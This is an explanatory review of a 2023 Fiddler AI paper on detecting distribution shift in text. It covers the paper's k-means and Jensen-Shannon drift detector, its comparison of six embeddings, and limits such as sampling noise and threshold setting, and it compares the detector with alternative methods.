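# Measuring Distribution Shift in Text: The 2023 Fiddler AI Paper by Krishnaram Kenthapadi and Colleagues

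## The problem and what the paper claims

Distribution shift, or data drift, occurs when the data a machine-learning model receives differ in make-up from the data its developers trained or tested it on. For example, a program that sorts a bank's incoming emails may do well on last year's mail and poorly on this year's because customers have begun to write about other things. *Measuring Distributional Shifts in Text* (Gupta, Rastegarpanah and colleagues, 2023) describes a way to quantify such changes in text. The method compares baseline data, a reference sample that usually comes from training or testing, with production data, which the model receives once it is in use. The larger the resulting number, the less the production data resemble the baseline. Most of the experiments address the narrower question of which numerical representation of text makes that number respond most strongly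 to a given change.

### Why watch the inputs

The direct way to learn whether a deployed model still works is to compare its answers with the correct ones, but often nobody has those yet. A lender finds out whether a loan was sound months or years after the model scored it, and a person who gets a bad reply from a chatbot may leave without complaining. Greco, Vacchetti and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Concept Drift Detection From Deep Learning Representations in Real-Time*, note that most drift detectors depend on correct answers and so are useless without them. *Matchmaker*, a paper on two models in service at a large cloud provider, lists the delay in getting correct answers, which it calls "ground truth latency", among the practical obstacles. The accuracy of those models fell by as much as 40%, even though the provider retrained them frequently.

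Inputs, by contrast, are available as soon as the model is in use. Gupta and colleagues therefore propose monitoring them, arguing that a shift in the inputs "could serve as an early indicator" of worse performance or odd behaviour. Where people and software share the work, an early warning could also prompt the system to pass cases to a human expert. The cautious wording is appropriate, because a change in the inputs gives a reason to suspect a problem with the model but does not measure its accuracy.

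The authors give three examples of drift in text. The first is a new topic in customer chats, as when a strike fills an airline's support queue with questions its chatbot has never had to answer. The second is spam or phishing mail that no longer resembles the mail used to train the filter. This shift may well be deliberate, since senders want wording that gets through. In the third, users of an application built on a large language model (LLM) may send prompts unlike the ones the developers tested. The model hasn't changed, but the test results no longer reflect how it is being used. All three examples are illustrations, and the experiments use newsgroup posts, online comments and food reviews, with no prompts.

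In *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, Seegmiller and Preum (2026) later studied prompts from WildChat, a collection of a million queries that members of the public sent to OpenAI models between April 2023 and May 2024. They compared sets of prompts using MAUVE, a measure on which 1 means alike and values near 0 mean far apart. Random samples of the collection scored 0.96 against each other. Prompts from earlier and later months scored 0.54 on average, and prompts from different places scored only 0.05.

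Seegmiller and Preum then tuned three open models, of 7 to 14 billion parameters, on one slice of the prompts and tested them on another. They compared each one with the same base model tuned on data from the test slice, and GPT-4o judged which answer was better. Models tuned on older data lost 44% of these comparisons and won 37%. Models tuned on data from a different group of users, or a different place, lost about 88%. The average of 73% is the share of comparisons lost, not a fall in accuracy. The losses did not simply follow the size of the shift. User groups differed slightly less than time periods did (0.61 against 0.54), yet the losses were twice as frequent. The study shows that real prompts drift and that small models tuned for one population perform worse as a result. It does not show how much a large general-purpose model would lose.

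### Turning text into numbers

Measuring a shift in text first requires turning each text into numbers. An embedding represents a text as a list of numbers, or vector, so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. "My card doesn't work" and "The payment will not go through" have no words in common, but a good embedding places them close together. It places "My printer doesn't work" farther away, even though that sentence shares three of its four words with the first. A method that only counts words would wrongly treat the card and printer sentences as the more similar pair.

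Gupta and colleagues compare six representations.

| Representation | Type | How it produces a vector | Role in the paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| TF-IDF | Word counts | Counts each word in the text and gives less weight to words that many texts contain | Extra comparison |
| Word2Vec | Small neural network | Learns one fixed vector per word; users add up or average these over a text | Baseline model |
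| BERT | Neural encoder | Computes a vector for each word that depends on the words around it; users pool these into one | Baseline model |
| Universal Sentence Encoder | Neural encoder | Computes a single vector for a whole sentence or short passage | Baseline model |
| Ada-001 | OpenAI embedding model | Returns one vector per text through OpenAI's online service | LLM-based |
| Ada-002 | OpenAI embedding model | Does the same, with 1,536 numbers per text | LLM-based |

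("Baseline model" here means an established model to compare against, and is unrelated to baseline data.) TF-IDF (term frequency-inverse document frequency) is the only one of the six that uses word counts alone. The other five come from neural networks, but the authors use "large language models" only for the two from OpenAI. That definition affects how to read the main result, that LLM-based embeddings in general respond more strongly to drift than classical ones, because the Universal Sentence Encoder counts as classical under that definition and still did about as well as the Ada models.

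Better embeddings could plausibly make better drift detectors. A change in the mix of topics should be easier to detect with an embedding that separates topics cleanly than with one that jumbles them, because the change then moves many texts from one region of the space to another. *Foundation Model's Embedded Representations May Detect Distribution Shift* (2023) offers some support from outside Fiddler. It compares two parts of Sentiment140, a set of tweets, one labelled by software and the other curated by people. The two parts look much alike on the surface, but in five of six models their embeddings fell into clearly separate groups, and the separation grew with the size of the model. The paper notes that differences in training data and architecture might also explain the trend.

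### Why histograms fail

Drift is easy to measure for a single number, such as the length of a customer message. An analyst divides the range of lengths into intervals, called bins, and calculates the share of baseline messages in each. The analyst then does the same for the production messages and compares the two histograms with a formula such as the Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD). Measured in bits, the JSD is 0 when the histograms are identical and 1 when they don't overlap.

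The obvious way to extend binning to vectors is to cut every dimension into intervals and treat each combination of intervals as a bin. With *b* intervals per dimension and *d* dimensions, this grid has *b*^*d* bins. The paper's main comparison uses vectors of 300 numbers, so a grid with ten intervals per dimension would have 10^300 bins.

Coarser intervals do not rescue the idea. Suppose the analyst cuts each dimension only once, into a low half and a high half:

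- 12 dimensions give 2^12 = 4,096 bins, already more than the 4,000 texts in each production sample that the authors build from newsgroup posts;
- 300 dimensions give 2^300, or about 2 × 10^90 bins.

Nearly every text would then be alone in its bin. Two samples from the same source would share almost no bins, so the JSD would be close to 1 and the monitor would report a drastic shift when nothing had changed. The authors also mention that nobody can know beforehand how fine the intervals should be.

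Keeping a separate histogram for each number in the vector can miss drift, and so can comparing the average baseline vector with the average production vector. Rastegarpanah rejects both shortcuts in Fiddler AI's *Monitoring Natural Language Processing and Computer Vision Models, Part 1*, a blog post of October 2022. In a simple example with two numbers per vector, half of the baseline texts lie at (0, 0) and half at (1, 1), while in production half lie at (0, 1) and half at (1, 0). The drift is total, because every production text is in a place where no baseline text was. Yet in both samples each number is 0 half of the time and 1 the other half, so the histograms and the average, (0.5, 0.5), are unchanged.

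Gupta and colleagues also consider trees, which split the space along one dimension at a time, but judge them inefficient for text because groups of similar texts rarely line up with single dimensions. They instead define the bins by running k-means clustering on the baseline data, an algorithm that gathers points into *k* groups around *k* centres. Each cluster is one bin, so ten clusters make ten bins whether the vectors have two numbers or 1,536.

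### Who wrote it, and who sells it

Gyandev Gupta, of the Indian Institute of Technology Bombay, and Bashir Rastegarpanah, of the monitoring company Fiddler AI, contributed equally as first authors. The other authors, in order, are Amalendu Iyer, Joshua Rubin and Krishnaram Kenthapadi, all of Fiddler. Kenthapadi was then Fiddler's chief scientist and, according to AI Council's speaker biography *Krishnaram Kenthapadi*, also its Chief AI Officer. Kenthapadi has since moved to Oracle as Chief Scientist, Healthcare AI, according to *Trustworthy Health AI*, a March 2026 seminar notice from UT Austin.

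Fiddler was selling the method before the paper appeared. The company added text and image monitoring to its commercial platform in July 2022, as SiliconANGLE's *Fiddler Labs upgrades its AI model monitoring platform* (2022) reported, and Rastegarpanah's post that October described the clustering method as "patent-pending". Fiddler AI's later summary of the paper, *The Advantage of Language Model-Based Embeddings*, calls it "patented". Buyers have included the US military, which received a prototype with the same feature, according to the Defense Innovation Unit's *Fiddler Labs* catalogue entry. The method is still in the product. Fiddler AI's current documentation, *Vector Monitoring*, describes k-means clustering of the baseline data and advises customers to start with three to eight clusters.

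The commercial stake has grown since the 2023 paper. Otto (2026), in *CrowdStrike moves to acquire Fiddler and Dreadnode*, writes that the security company CrowdStrike has signed an agreement to buy Fiddler. The Wall Street Journal put the price at $400 million. CrowdStrike announced the deal in early November 2026, before it had closed.

Fiddler's commercial interest is in the detector, which it sells. The embeddings in the comparison come from elsewhere, and the company had no obvious reason to want OpenAI's to beat the others. In a February 2023 post, *Monitoring Natural Language Processing and Computer Vision Models, Part 3*, Fiddler AI even told customers that Word2Vec or TF-IDF can be sensitive enough in some cases. Claims about how well the detector works warrant more caution, because the evidence for them comes mainly from the company selling it.

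### Five claims and a common misreading

The authors list five contributions:

1. a new clustering-based method and system for measuring data drift in embedding spaces;
2. the use of LLM-based embeddings for drift monitoring;
3. drift sensitivity, meaning how strongly the drift value responds to a given change in the data, as a yardstick for comparing embedding models;
4. an experimental study of how well different embedding models register drift;
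5. lessons from 18 months of running the system on Fiddler's platform.

The method is new only in its application to text, through embeddings. Earlier researchers had already used clusters as bins for numerical and categorical data, and Gupta and colleagues acknowledge the similarity. Other researchers may or may not find the proposed yardstick useful, and the lessons from practice rest on the company's own experience with its customers. The experimental study is the only part that an outsider could check by repeating it.

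Every experiment in that study uses the same detector, which applies Jensen-Shannon divergence to k-means clusters. The experiments vary the embedding, the number of clusters or the length of the vectors, but none compares the detector with its rivals. The "advantage" in the title is that of some embeddings over others within this detector. Readers may well think that the detector outperformed its rivals, because of the title and because Fiddler's summary says that the approach "stands out" for capturing subtle shifts.

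*Measuring Distribution Shift in Text* reviews several rival methods, including the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares two samples of a single variable, and Maximum Mean Discrepancy, which compares whole sets of vectors without bins. DataEval's software tutorial, *Monitor shifts in operational data*, describes four strategies: a statistical test on each feature, a kernel test of the Maximum Mean Discrepancy kind, a classifier that tries to tell old data from new, and a comparison of distances between nearest neighbours. Any of these could run on the same Ada-002 vectors. A fair comparison would use the same embedding throughout, set each detector to the same rate of false alarms on unchanged data, and count how many real changes each one detects.

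In a Delft thesis, *Balancing Efficiency and Sensitivity in Embedding-Based Concept Drift Detection for Deep Learning*, Bruin (2025) compared drift measures that work directly on the embedding vectors with measures that compare distributions. In tests with artificial drift, the vector-based measures responded quickly to small shifts but soon levelled off, which makes them poor at telling a moderate shift from a severe one. The choice of drift measure therefore matters whichever embedding supplies the vectors.

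## Computing a drift value and setting an alarm

Gupta and colleagues describe their detector as two short algorithms. The first processes the baseline data, and the second compares production data with it. Both take vectors as input, so whoever runs the monitor must first embed all the texts with the same model. Switching models partway through would look like drift, because vectors from different models are not comparable.

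### From texts to a number

In order, the steps are:

1. Embed the baseline texts and choose a number of clusters, *k*.
2. Run k-means. It starts from *k* provisional centres, assigns each vector to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its vectors, and repeats the last two steps until the assignments settle. The final centres are the centroids.
3. Count the baseline texts in each cluster and divide by the total, which gives the baseline shares.
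4. Freeze the centroids.
5. Embed the production texts and assign each to its nearest centroid.
6. Count and divide again, which gives the production shares.
7. Calculate the JSD between the two sets of shares. The result is the drift value.

The second algorithm, as printed, begins by running the first one again. K-means usually starts from random centres, so running the pseudocode as written each day could produce different clusters, and a different drift value, from the same data. According to the paper's text, the centroids should stay fixed, which in practice means clustering once and storing the result.

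For baseline shares *pᵢ* and production shares *qᵢ*, the formula is

JSD = ½ Σ *pᵢ* log₂(*pᵢ*/*mᵢ*) + ½ Σ *qᵢ* log₂(*qᵢ*/*mᵢ*), where *mᵢ* = (*pᵢ* + *qᵢ*)/2.

Each half of the formula measures how far one sample is from the midpoint of the two. A cluster that is empty in one sample adds nothing to that sample's sum, so the formula still works when a topic disappears.

Suppose a bank's support messages fall into three clusters, about cards, loans and fees. The baseline shares are (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and the production shares are (0.2, 0.3, 0.5), so the midpoint is (0.35, 0.3, 0.35). The baseline sum is 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.35) + 0.3 × log₂(1) + 0.2 × log₂(0.2/0.35), or 0.257 + 0 − 0.161 = 0.096. The production sum is the same because the cards and fees shares are swapped, so the drift value is about 0.096 bits. Cards and fees each contribute half of it and loans contribute nothing, so the calculation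 also indicates which clusters changed.

The value may seem low for a change that affected 30% of the messages. *Bootstrap Methods for the Empirical Study of Decision-Making and Information Flows* (2013) interprets the JSD with a coin toss. Someone tosses a coin to pick one of the two samples, draws a text from it and reveals only the text's cluster. The JSD is how much information the cluster gives about which sample was picked, out of a possible 1 bit. In the bank example, one message's cluster gives less than a tenth of a bit. The drift value also shrinks faster than the shift itself. If only 5% of the messages moved from cards to fees, the shift would be a sixth as large, but the drift value would be about a thirtieth as large, at 0.003 bits.

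Gupta and colleagues do not state which base of logarithm they use. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat, the maximum is 0.693 and the bank example comes to 0.066. Some analysts take the square root, which is a true distance, and would get 0.31 from the value in bits. Neither the base nor the square root changes which of two days drifted more, but an alarm threshold is meaningless unless both choices are stated.

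### What the shares cannot register

The drift value depends only on how many texts are in each cluster, so it misses changes within a cluster. If customers who used to report lost cards now report fraudulent card payments, and both kinds of message lie nearest the "cards" centroid, that cluster's share stays at 0.5 and the drift value at 0. In *Concept Drift Detection via Equal Intensity k-means Space Partitioning*, Liu, Lu and Zhang (2020), whose earlier clustering detector Gupta and colleagues cite, call a region where rises and falls cancel out an "offset partition". They recommend compact clusters that do not span gaps in the data, but add that no design can avoid the problem entirely, because nobody knows beforehand which way the data will move.

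A new topic causes a related difficulty because the second algorithm assigns every text to an old centroid, however distant. Suppose questions about a cyberattack make up 10% of the bank's messages. If all of them are assigned to the "fees" cluster, the shares become (0.45, 0.27, 0.28) and the drift value is about 0.006 bits. An ordinary rise in questions about fees could produce the same value. If the new messages divide among the clusters in the old proportions, the value is 0.

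In *Dimension-Calibrated Unexplained Mass*, Asadi (2026) tested the two kinds of change separately on seven datasets of numerical records rather than text. Asadi scored detectors by AUC, the chance that a detector gives a drifted batch a higher drift score than a normal one (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). When the mix of known groups changed, Liu, Lu and Zhang's detector scored at least 0.90 on six of the seven datasets. When 10% of the records in each batch were anomalous instead, it scored 0.50 and 0.67 on two datasets where its rules had produced only two clusters.

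Asadi proposes recording the "unexplained mass", the share of points that lie too far from every known group. With only 2% anomalies in a batch, this measure averaged 0.86, against 0.55 to 0.58 for detectors that count points in bins. Unlike bin counting, it cannot detect a new mix of old groups, so the two measures would complement each other. Unexplained mass is easy to add because step 5 already calculates the distance from each text to its centroid. However, text embeddings have hundreds of dimensions, while Asadi's data had at most 64, and the underlying model's false-alarm rates worsened above about 36.

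Fiddler AI's current documentation for its commercial product describes drift scores based on changes in "cluster distributions and centroid distances", whereas the 2023 paper uses cluster shares alone. A score that included distances could respond to a new topic and to some movements inside a cluster. The documentation gives no formula, so customers cannot tell how much weight the distances have or whether the paper's results apply to the scores they see.

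### How much drift appears by chance

Two random samples from the same source rarely have exactly the same shares. Because the JSD is never negative, these chance differences do not average out to zero. *Similarity of symbol frequency distributions with heavy tails* (2015) points out that the true divergence in this case is 0, so the expected measurement is pure bias.

A short derivation gives the size of the bias. Suppose the baseline has *n* texts, the production sample has *m*, and both come from the same source with true shares *pᵢ*.

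- For small differences, the JSD in nats is about ⅛ Σ (difference in measured shares)²/*pᵢ*.
- Random sampling gives each squared difference an expected value of *pᵢ*(1 − *pᵢ*)(1/*n* + 1/*m*).
- Dividing by *pᵢ* leaves 1 − *pᵢ*, and these terms add up to *k* − 1, because the shares add up to 1.

When there is no drift, the expected drift value is therefore about (*k* − 1)/8 × (1/*n* + 1/*m*) nats. Gupta and colleagues do not estimate this noise. The formula agrees with a theorem in Karasan and Hekimoğlu's *Statistical Properties and Power Analysis of Divergence Measures* (2026). They also derive that the values produced by chance follow a chi-squared distribution with *k* − 1 degrees of freedom, multiplied by ⅛(1/*n* + 1/*m*).

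Some of the paper's production samples contain 600 texts. For samples of this size and a baseline large enough to add negligible noise, the formula gives about 0.002 nats with 10 clusters and 0.02 nats with 100. The table converts these values to bits. They are calculated from the theorem, not measured on the paper's data.

| Clusters | Average production texts per cluster | Average drift value with no drift (bits) | Value that chance exceeds 5% of the time (bits) |
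|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 120 | 0.001 | 0.003 |
| 10 | 60 | 0.003 | 0.005 |
| 50 | 12 | 0.015 | 0.020 |
| 100 | 6 | 0.030 | 0.037 |

The bank example's drift of 0.096 bits would stand out from the noise in any row. A shift of 0.01 bits would be obvious with 10 clusters, but with 100 clusters it would be only a third of the average noise.

This complicates the paper's advice on choosing *k*. Gupta and colleagues write that more clusters make the measurement more sensitive. They suggest a binary search for the largest *k* that still leaves enough data in each cluster, but don't say how much is enough. Finer clusters can reveal changes that coarse ones hide. However, splitting a cluster can never lower the JSD between two samples, even when they differ only by chance, so part of any rise in JSD as *k* grows is noise.

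A minimum cluster size limits the noise only if it is fairly high. Karasan and Hekimoğlu ask for at least 5 expected observations per bin, which would allow up to 120 equal clusters for 600 texts. Liu, Lu and Zhang require 50 observations per cluster, which would allow 12. An analyst can check whether extra clusters help by comparing the drift value at each *k* with the value from unchanged data at the same *k*.

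Karasan and Hekimoğlu's simulations suggest that the theorem is a usable guide. With an intended false-alarm rate of 5%, the JSD test raised false alarms in 3.4% to 4.7% of trials. They recommend at least 400 observations in the smaller sample. The test also misses more shifts when samples are small. It detected a shift of 0.25 standard deviations 27% of the time with 200 observations per sample and 97% of the time with 1,000. The theorem assumes independent observations and bins chosen in advance, but customer messages often arrive in related bursts and k-means fits its clusters to the baseline, so real noise may well be greater.

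### Setting the threshold

The algorithms' last step is to calculate the drift value. Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer (2023), in *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift*, divide drift detection into four stages: collect the data, describe them, calculate a difference, and normalise it. Normalisation is necessary because the raw difference depends on the method and the data, so a value of 0.02 may be alarming in one system and routine in another. Gupta and colleagues leave this stage to the user, who can set an alert for values above a "desired threshold".

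The user can find a threshold by measuring what the detector does when nothing has changed:

1. Set aside part of the baseline data and run k-means on the rest.
2. Draw a random sample from the reserved part, as large as a typical day's production data.
3. Calculate its drift value in the usual way.
4. Repeat about 1,000 times and sort the results.
5. Choose a high percentile as the threshold.

A daily monitor set at the 95th percentile will raise about 18 false alarms a year, while one set at the 99.9th will raise about one every three years. With 10 clusters and 600 texts a day, the chi-squared formula gives an only slightly higher threshold for the 99.9th percentile, 0.008 bits instead of 0.005. The user must recalculate the threshold whenever the sample size or the number of clusters changes.

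Random samples mix texts from different days, which is a drawback because real traffic may differ between Sundays and Mondays every week without anything being wrong. If records allow, it is better to use whole past days when the model is known to have worked well.

Liu, Guo and Dong (2026), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, applied such a procedure to queries sent to language-model services. They compared batches of 1,500 normal queries with each other 1,000 times and set the alarm threshold at the 95th percentile of the scores. On fresh normal batches, the detector raised false alarms 0.3% of the time instead of the expected 5%, probably because they averaged each live score over 20 comparisons but based the threshold on single comparisons, which vary more. Calculating both the same way would bring the false alarm rate closer to 5%.

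A fixed threshold can fail badly when samples are small. Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, simulated 30 days of monitoring on Adult Income, a table of 14 features for about 30,000 people. Each day's batch came from the same data as the reference set, so any alarm was false. Singh varied the batch size from 50 to 500 and repeated each run five times. One detector was the Population Stability Index (PSI), a histogram measure common in banking, with 10 bins and the industry's usual threshold of 0.2.

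| Records per day | Days with a false PSI alarm, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| 50 | 30 |
| 100 | 29 |
| 150 | 12.2 |
| 200 | 1.6 |
| 250 | 0.4 |
| 300 or more | 0 |

The noise formula explains the first row. According to Karasan and Hekimoğlu, the PSI is about eight times the JSD (in nats) when nothing has changed, so 10 bins and 50 records produce an average PSI of 0.18 by chance. With 14 features to check, at least one will exceed 0.2 almost every day. The study tested tabular data, not clusters of text embeddings, but the same problem should arise with clusters because their drift value also compares two histograms.

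Singh also reports that a Bonferroni correction, which makes each test stricter when many are run, greatly reduced false alarms for the other detectors. But the detailed results list identical counts with and without the correction.

In its documentation, Fiddler tells customers to set thresholds that balance sensitivity against false positives, but doesn't explain how. It suggests starting with three to eight clusters, fewer than the 10 used in most of the paper's experiments. Using fewer clusters would at least reduce noise for a customer with little daily traffic.

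### Other ways to compare the vectors

Clustering has practical advantages. The monitor needs to store only *k* centroids and their shares, and it can identify which cluster changed. In a customer's search queries, for example, one cluster accounted for most of the drift. Detectors that work on the vectors without clusters avoid the blind spots but lose some of these advantages.

The table below combines Asadi's results with a second experiment by Singh, who gradually raised the ages in the Adult Income data by up to 20 years, in batches of 200.

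| Detector | AUC when 10% of records are anomalous (Asadi) | AUC when the mix of known groups changes (Asadi) | Share of drifting days detected (Singh) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum mean discrepancy | 0.93–1.00 | 0.98–1.00 | 0% |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests | 0.92–0.99 | 0.88–1.00 | 90% |
| Classifier, old against new | 0.88–0.99 | 0.76–1.00 | 46% |
| Clustering (Liu, Lu and Zhang) | 0.50–1.00 | 0.62–1.00 | Not tested |

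Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares how similar texts are within each sample with how similar they are across the two samples. If nothing has changed, a production text resembles the baseline texts as much as it resembles other production texts, and the result is close to 0. MMD has no bins, so it can respond to movement within a topic as well as to new topics. However, it requires more computation than binning. Comparing 4,000 texts with 4,000 others takes 16 million similarity calculations, not counting the comparisons within each sample, while assigning 4,000 texts to 10 centroids takes 40,000 distance calculations.

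MMD also requires a choice of kernel, the function that scores similarity. Singh's 0% shows how badly MMD can perform with a poor choice. Singh used default settings and changed only one of 14 features. MMD also doesn't identify what changed. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) applies MMD to embeddings from classifiers that screen text for safety, and sets the threshold by reshuffling the reference data 1,000 times.

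The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test finds the largest gap between two cumulative distributions of a single number. To use it on embeddings, an analyst runs it on every dimension. With 300 dimensions and a 5% error rate, about 15 tests would give false alarms by chance, so *Failing Loudly* (2018) applies the Bonferroni correction and raises an alarm only if the smallest p-value is below 5% divided by the number of dimensions. The tests are quick and need no clusters, but they miss changes that leave each dimension's distribution intact, as in Rastegarpanah's example of points that switch corners of a square. The correction also makes faint shifts harder to detect. The test suited Singh's age shift because all of the change was in one feature. Asadi ran the test along the main directions of variation in the data rather than on the original dimensions.

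The third alternative is to train a classifier to tell baseline texts from production texts and test it on examples it has not seen. If it does no better than guessing, the samples are probably alike. Evidently AI, which makes an open-source monitoring tool, compared this approach with MMD and others on embeddings of Wikipedia comments, news and food reviews. It recommends the classifier as a default because the score is easy to interpret and the results were consistent across embeddings. MMD was the slowest method. The classifier can also identify the most distinctive production texts for a person to read. But it must be retrained for every comparison, and a weak classifier may miss a real change. Evidently did not test clustering, so its comparison does not show whether Fiddler's customers would do better with a classifier.

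The smallest useful change would be to keep the clusters and replace the JSD with a statistical test. Liu, Lu and Zhang apply Pearson's chi-squared test to the cluster counts. Unlike the JSD, this test accounts for sample size and provides a threshold for any chosen false-alarm rate. Their method also adjusts k-means so that the clusters hold similar numbers of points. In eight tests on real numerical data, it raised false alarms 4.5% of the time and missed 32.6% of real changes. Ordinary k-means with the same chi-squared test raised false alarms 2.4% of the time and missed 33.7%, so Fiddler's existing clusters would probably suffice.

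## Choosing the embedding and the number of clusters

Gupta and colleagues tested their six embeddings on three datasets, then varied the number of clusters and the vector length to see how much each affects the drift value.

### The data

| Dataset | Texts | Baseline data | Production data | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 Newsgroups | 8,966 posts to online discussion groups in five categories: science, computer, religion, for sale and recreation | A random 40% | 4,000 posts per scenario | The share of chosen categories |
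| Civil Comments | Online comments, each with a toxicity label and one of eight identity tags, such as "female" or "Muslim" | 40% | 600 comments per scenario | The share of chosen tags |
| Amazon Fine Food Reviews | Customer reviews from the ten years to October 2012 | Reviews from 2006 and 2007 | Reviews from later years | Whatever changed in reality |

For the first two datasets, Kenthapadi and his colleagues created the drift themselves by drawing more or fewer texts from chosen categories or tags, so they know how much the mix changed. This drift is unusually simple because the science posts in the production data are of the same kind as those in the baseline, and only their number changes. Some posts almost certainly appear more than once. A scenario with 60% science requires 2,400 science posts, but only about 5,400 posts across all five categories remain outside the baseline, and science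 makes up roughly a quarter of the dataset.

The Amazon reviews contain real drift, but nobody knows how much. New products, longer reviews or different customers could all raise the drift value. If one embedding gives a higher value than another for 2010, it might be capturing the same change better or responding to something trivial.

### How the six embeddings compared

For the main comparison, the authors used 10 clusters and vectors of 300 numbers, cutting longer vectors to that length. Word2Vec did poorly on all three datasets. TF-IDF and BERT did well in some scenarios and badly in others, which the authors think "could be related to specific vocabulary or model settings". The Universal Sentence Encoder, Ada-001 and Ada-002 all did well, and none was consistently the best.

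The results appear as curves, without a table of values, and drift sensitivity has no formula. In practice, an embedding counts as more sensitive if its curve is higher. Readers can see the order of the curves but would have to measure the plots to learn how large the differences are.

### A ceiling on the drift value

The plots for the newsgroups and Civil Comments include an extra curve for the JSD of the labels. Kenthapadi and colleagues calculate it directly from the shares of the categories or tags, without embedding or clustering. A vertical line marks the baseline mix, where the label JSD is zero.

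If only the mix of categories changes, no embedding can produce a drift value above this curve except through sampling noise. This follows from the data processing inequality, a theorem that processing data cannot add information about their origin. In the coin-toss interpretation of the JSD, knowing that a post is about science helps identify which sample it came from if science is more common in production. Also knowing the post's cluster does not help, because science posts fall into the clusters in the same proportions in both samples. The cluster alone therefore cannot give more information than the category.

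For example, if science rises from 25% to 60% of the posts and the other categories shrink in proportion, only the split between science and everything else changes. The calculation therefore compares (0.25, 0.75) with (0.60, 0.40), and the midpoint is (0.425, 0.575). The two sums in the JSD formula are 0.096 and 0.089, and their average gives a ceiling of about 0.093 bits. An embedding reaches this ceiling if no cluster mixes science posts with others.

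An embedding that separates the topics less cleanly gives a drift value below the ceiling. Suppose one cluster holds 80% of the science posts and 10% of all the others, while the remaining posts are evenly mixed across the other nine clusters. That cluster's share rises from 27.5% to 52%, and the drift value is about 0.046 bits, half of the ceiling. The paper could have divided each drift value by the label JSD to give a score from 0 to 1 that readers could compare across datasets.

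The choice of embedding matters most for small shifts, near the vertical line in the plots. At the far end, where the curves are furthest apart, every reasonable embedding would trigger the alarm, so a higher score there does not improve detection. With 600 texts and 10 clusters, the score exceeds 0.005 bits by chance about 5% of the time, so a monitor using either clustering in the example would easily detect a rise in science to 60%. If science rises only to 35%, the ceiling is 0.009 bits and the mixed clustering scores 0.004. The chi-squared approximation then implies that a monitor with perfect clusters would raise an alarm for about 98% of such batches, and one with the mixed clusters for about 74%.

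### How many clusters, and how many dimensions

Kenthapadi and colleagues varied the number of clusters in one fixed scenario per dataset: newsgroup posts with 60% science, comments with 60% tagged "female", and the Amazon reviews of 2010. The drift value rose with the number of clusters, then levelled off at about 10 for the newsgroups and comments and at 6 or 7 for the reviews. They chose 10 for the main comparison because of the newsgroup result.

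The ceiling helps explain why the curves flatten. Once the clusters separate science posts from the rest, there is no more real drift to detect, and splitting them further only adds noise. The range of 6 to 10 therefore suits data with a handful of broad topics, one of which grows. Detecting a shift from space to medicine within science might require more clusters. Even so, the result is a reason for caution about the paper's advice to use as many clusters as the data allow. With 4,000 texts and a minimum of 50 per cluster, following that advice could produce 80 clusters, far beyond the point where adding more stopped helping in these experiments.

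For the third experiment, Kenthapadi and colleagues kept the same scenarios and 10 clusters but used only a random subset of the numbers in each vector. They repeated each measurement five times and report the average and the spread. Sensitivity levelled off at around 256 numbers regardless of the vector's full length, and earlier for long vectors such as Ada-002's. They conclude that the large models' sensitivity does not come from the length of their vectors, which may hold redundant information.

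This is plausible because k-means only has to find the nearest centroid, and the squared distance to a centroid is a sum over all the numbers in the vector. If each number contributes a little, a few hundred chosen at random give a good estimate of the sum. TF-IDF vectors are different because most of their entries are zero and a few words can decide where a text belongs. Kenthapadi and colleagues offer a similar explanation for the unstable TF-IDF curves in both experiments. They also acknowledge that the plateau at 256 could depend on their use of 10 clusters throughout.

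This experiment partly answers the objection that cutting every vector to 300 numbers may have put OpenAI's Ada-002 at a disadvantage in the main comparison. The cut keeps 59% of a Universal Sentence Encoder vector but only 20% of an Ada-002 vector. If 256 numbers sampled at random from an Ada-002 vector work nearly as well as all 1,536, the cut probably had little effect on Ada-002's results. However, the main comparison truncated the vectors instead of sampling them at random, and the end of a vector may not be equivalent to the beginning. The experiment also doesn't address the limit on TF-IDF, which used a vocabulary of 300 terms in every experiment.

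### Is it the language model that helps?

The paper's main claim in favor of LLM-based embeddings fits its own results poorly. The Universal Sentence Encoder, a 2018 model that counts as classical, performed about as well as both OpenAI models, while BERT, itself a language model, did worse. The LLM group had only two models, both from OpenAI, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of using a large language model from whatever else OpenAI did to make good embeddings.

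The training objective is a more likely explanation. BERT's developers trained it to fill in missing words, which does not require that two sentences with similar meanings get similar vectors. As *Comment-level Topic Drift Analysis in the Reddit Corpus* (2026) explains, Sentence-BERT's developers later continued BERT's training on pairs of sentences so that the distance between vectors would reflect difference in meaning. The Universal Sentence Encoder and the Ada models were also built to embed whole texts. Gupta and colleagues could have tested this explanation by running both BERT and Sentence-BERT through their detector, since the two share an architecture and differ mainly in training.

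BERT's uneven results might also depend on how the authors combined its word vectors into one vector per text, which they do not describe. *Text-ADBench* (2025), a benchmark for finding anomalous texts, varies this step, known as pooling. It combines different models, including BERT and Ada-002, with different pooling methods to produce 33 representations of each dataset.

The best embedding also depends on the kind of change. *Temporal Flattening in LLM-Generated Text* (2026) compares how the writing of people and of language models changes over time. The human writing drifted more in 68% to 80% of matched pairs on average when measured with sentence embeddings, but in only 22% to 26% when measured with TF-IDF. With E5-Large in place of the smaller sentence encoder MiniLM, the human writing still drifted more in 68% of pairs. People changed their subjects and meanings more, while the models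 changed their vocabulary more. A monitor for new slang in spam might therefore do better with word counts than with a sentence embedding that treats the old and new words as equivalent.

### Sensitivity and false alarms

Gupta and colleagues report no false-alarm rate for any embedding. Each synthetic plot includes one point where nothing has changed, the baseline mix, but one value is not enough to estimate how often an unchanged batch would exceed a threshold. The omission is less serious within their own set-up, because sampling noise depends mainly on the number of clusters and texts, which are the same for all six embeddings. But live traffic also varies in harmless ways, and an embedding that responds strongly to a new topic may respond just as strongly to the usual Monday complaints.

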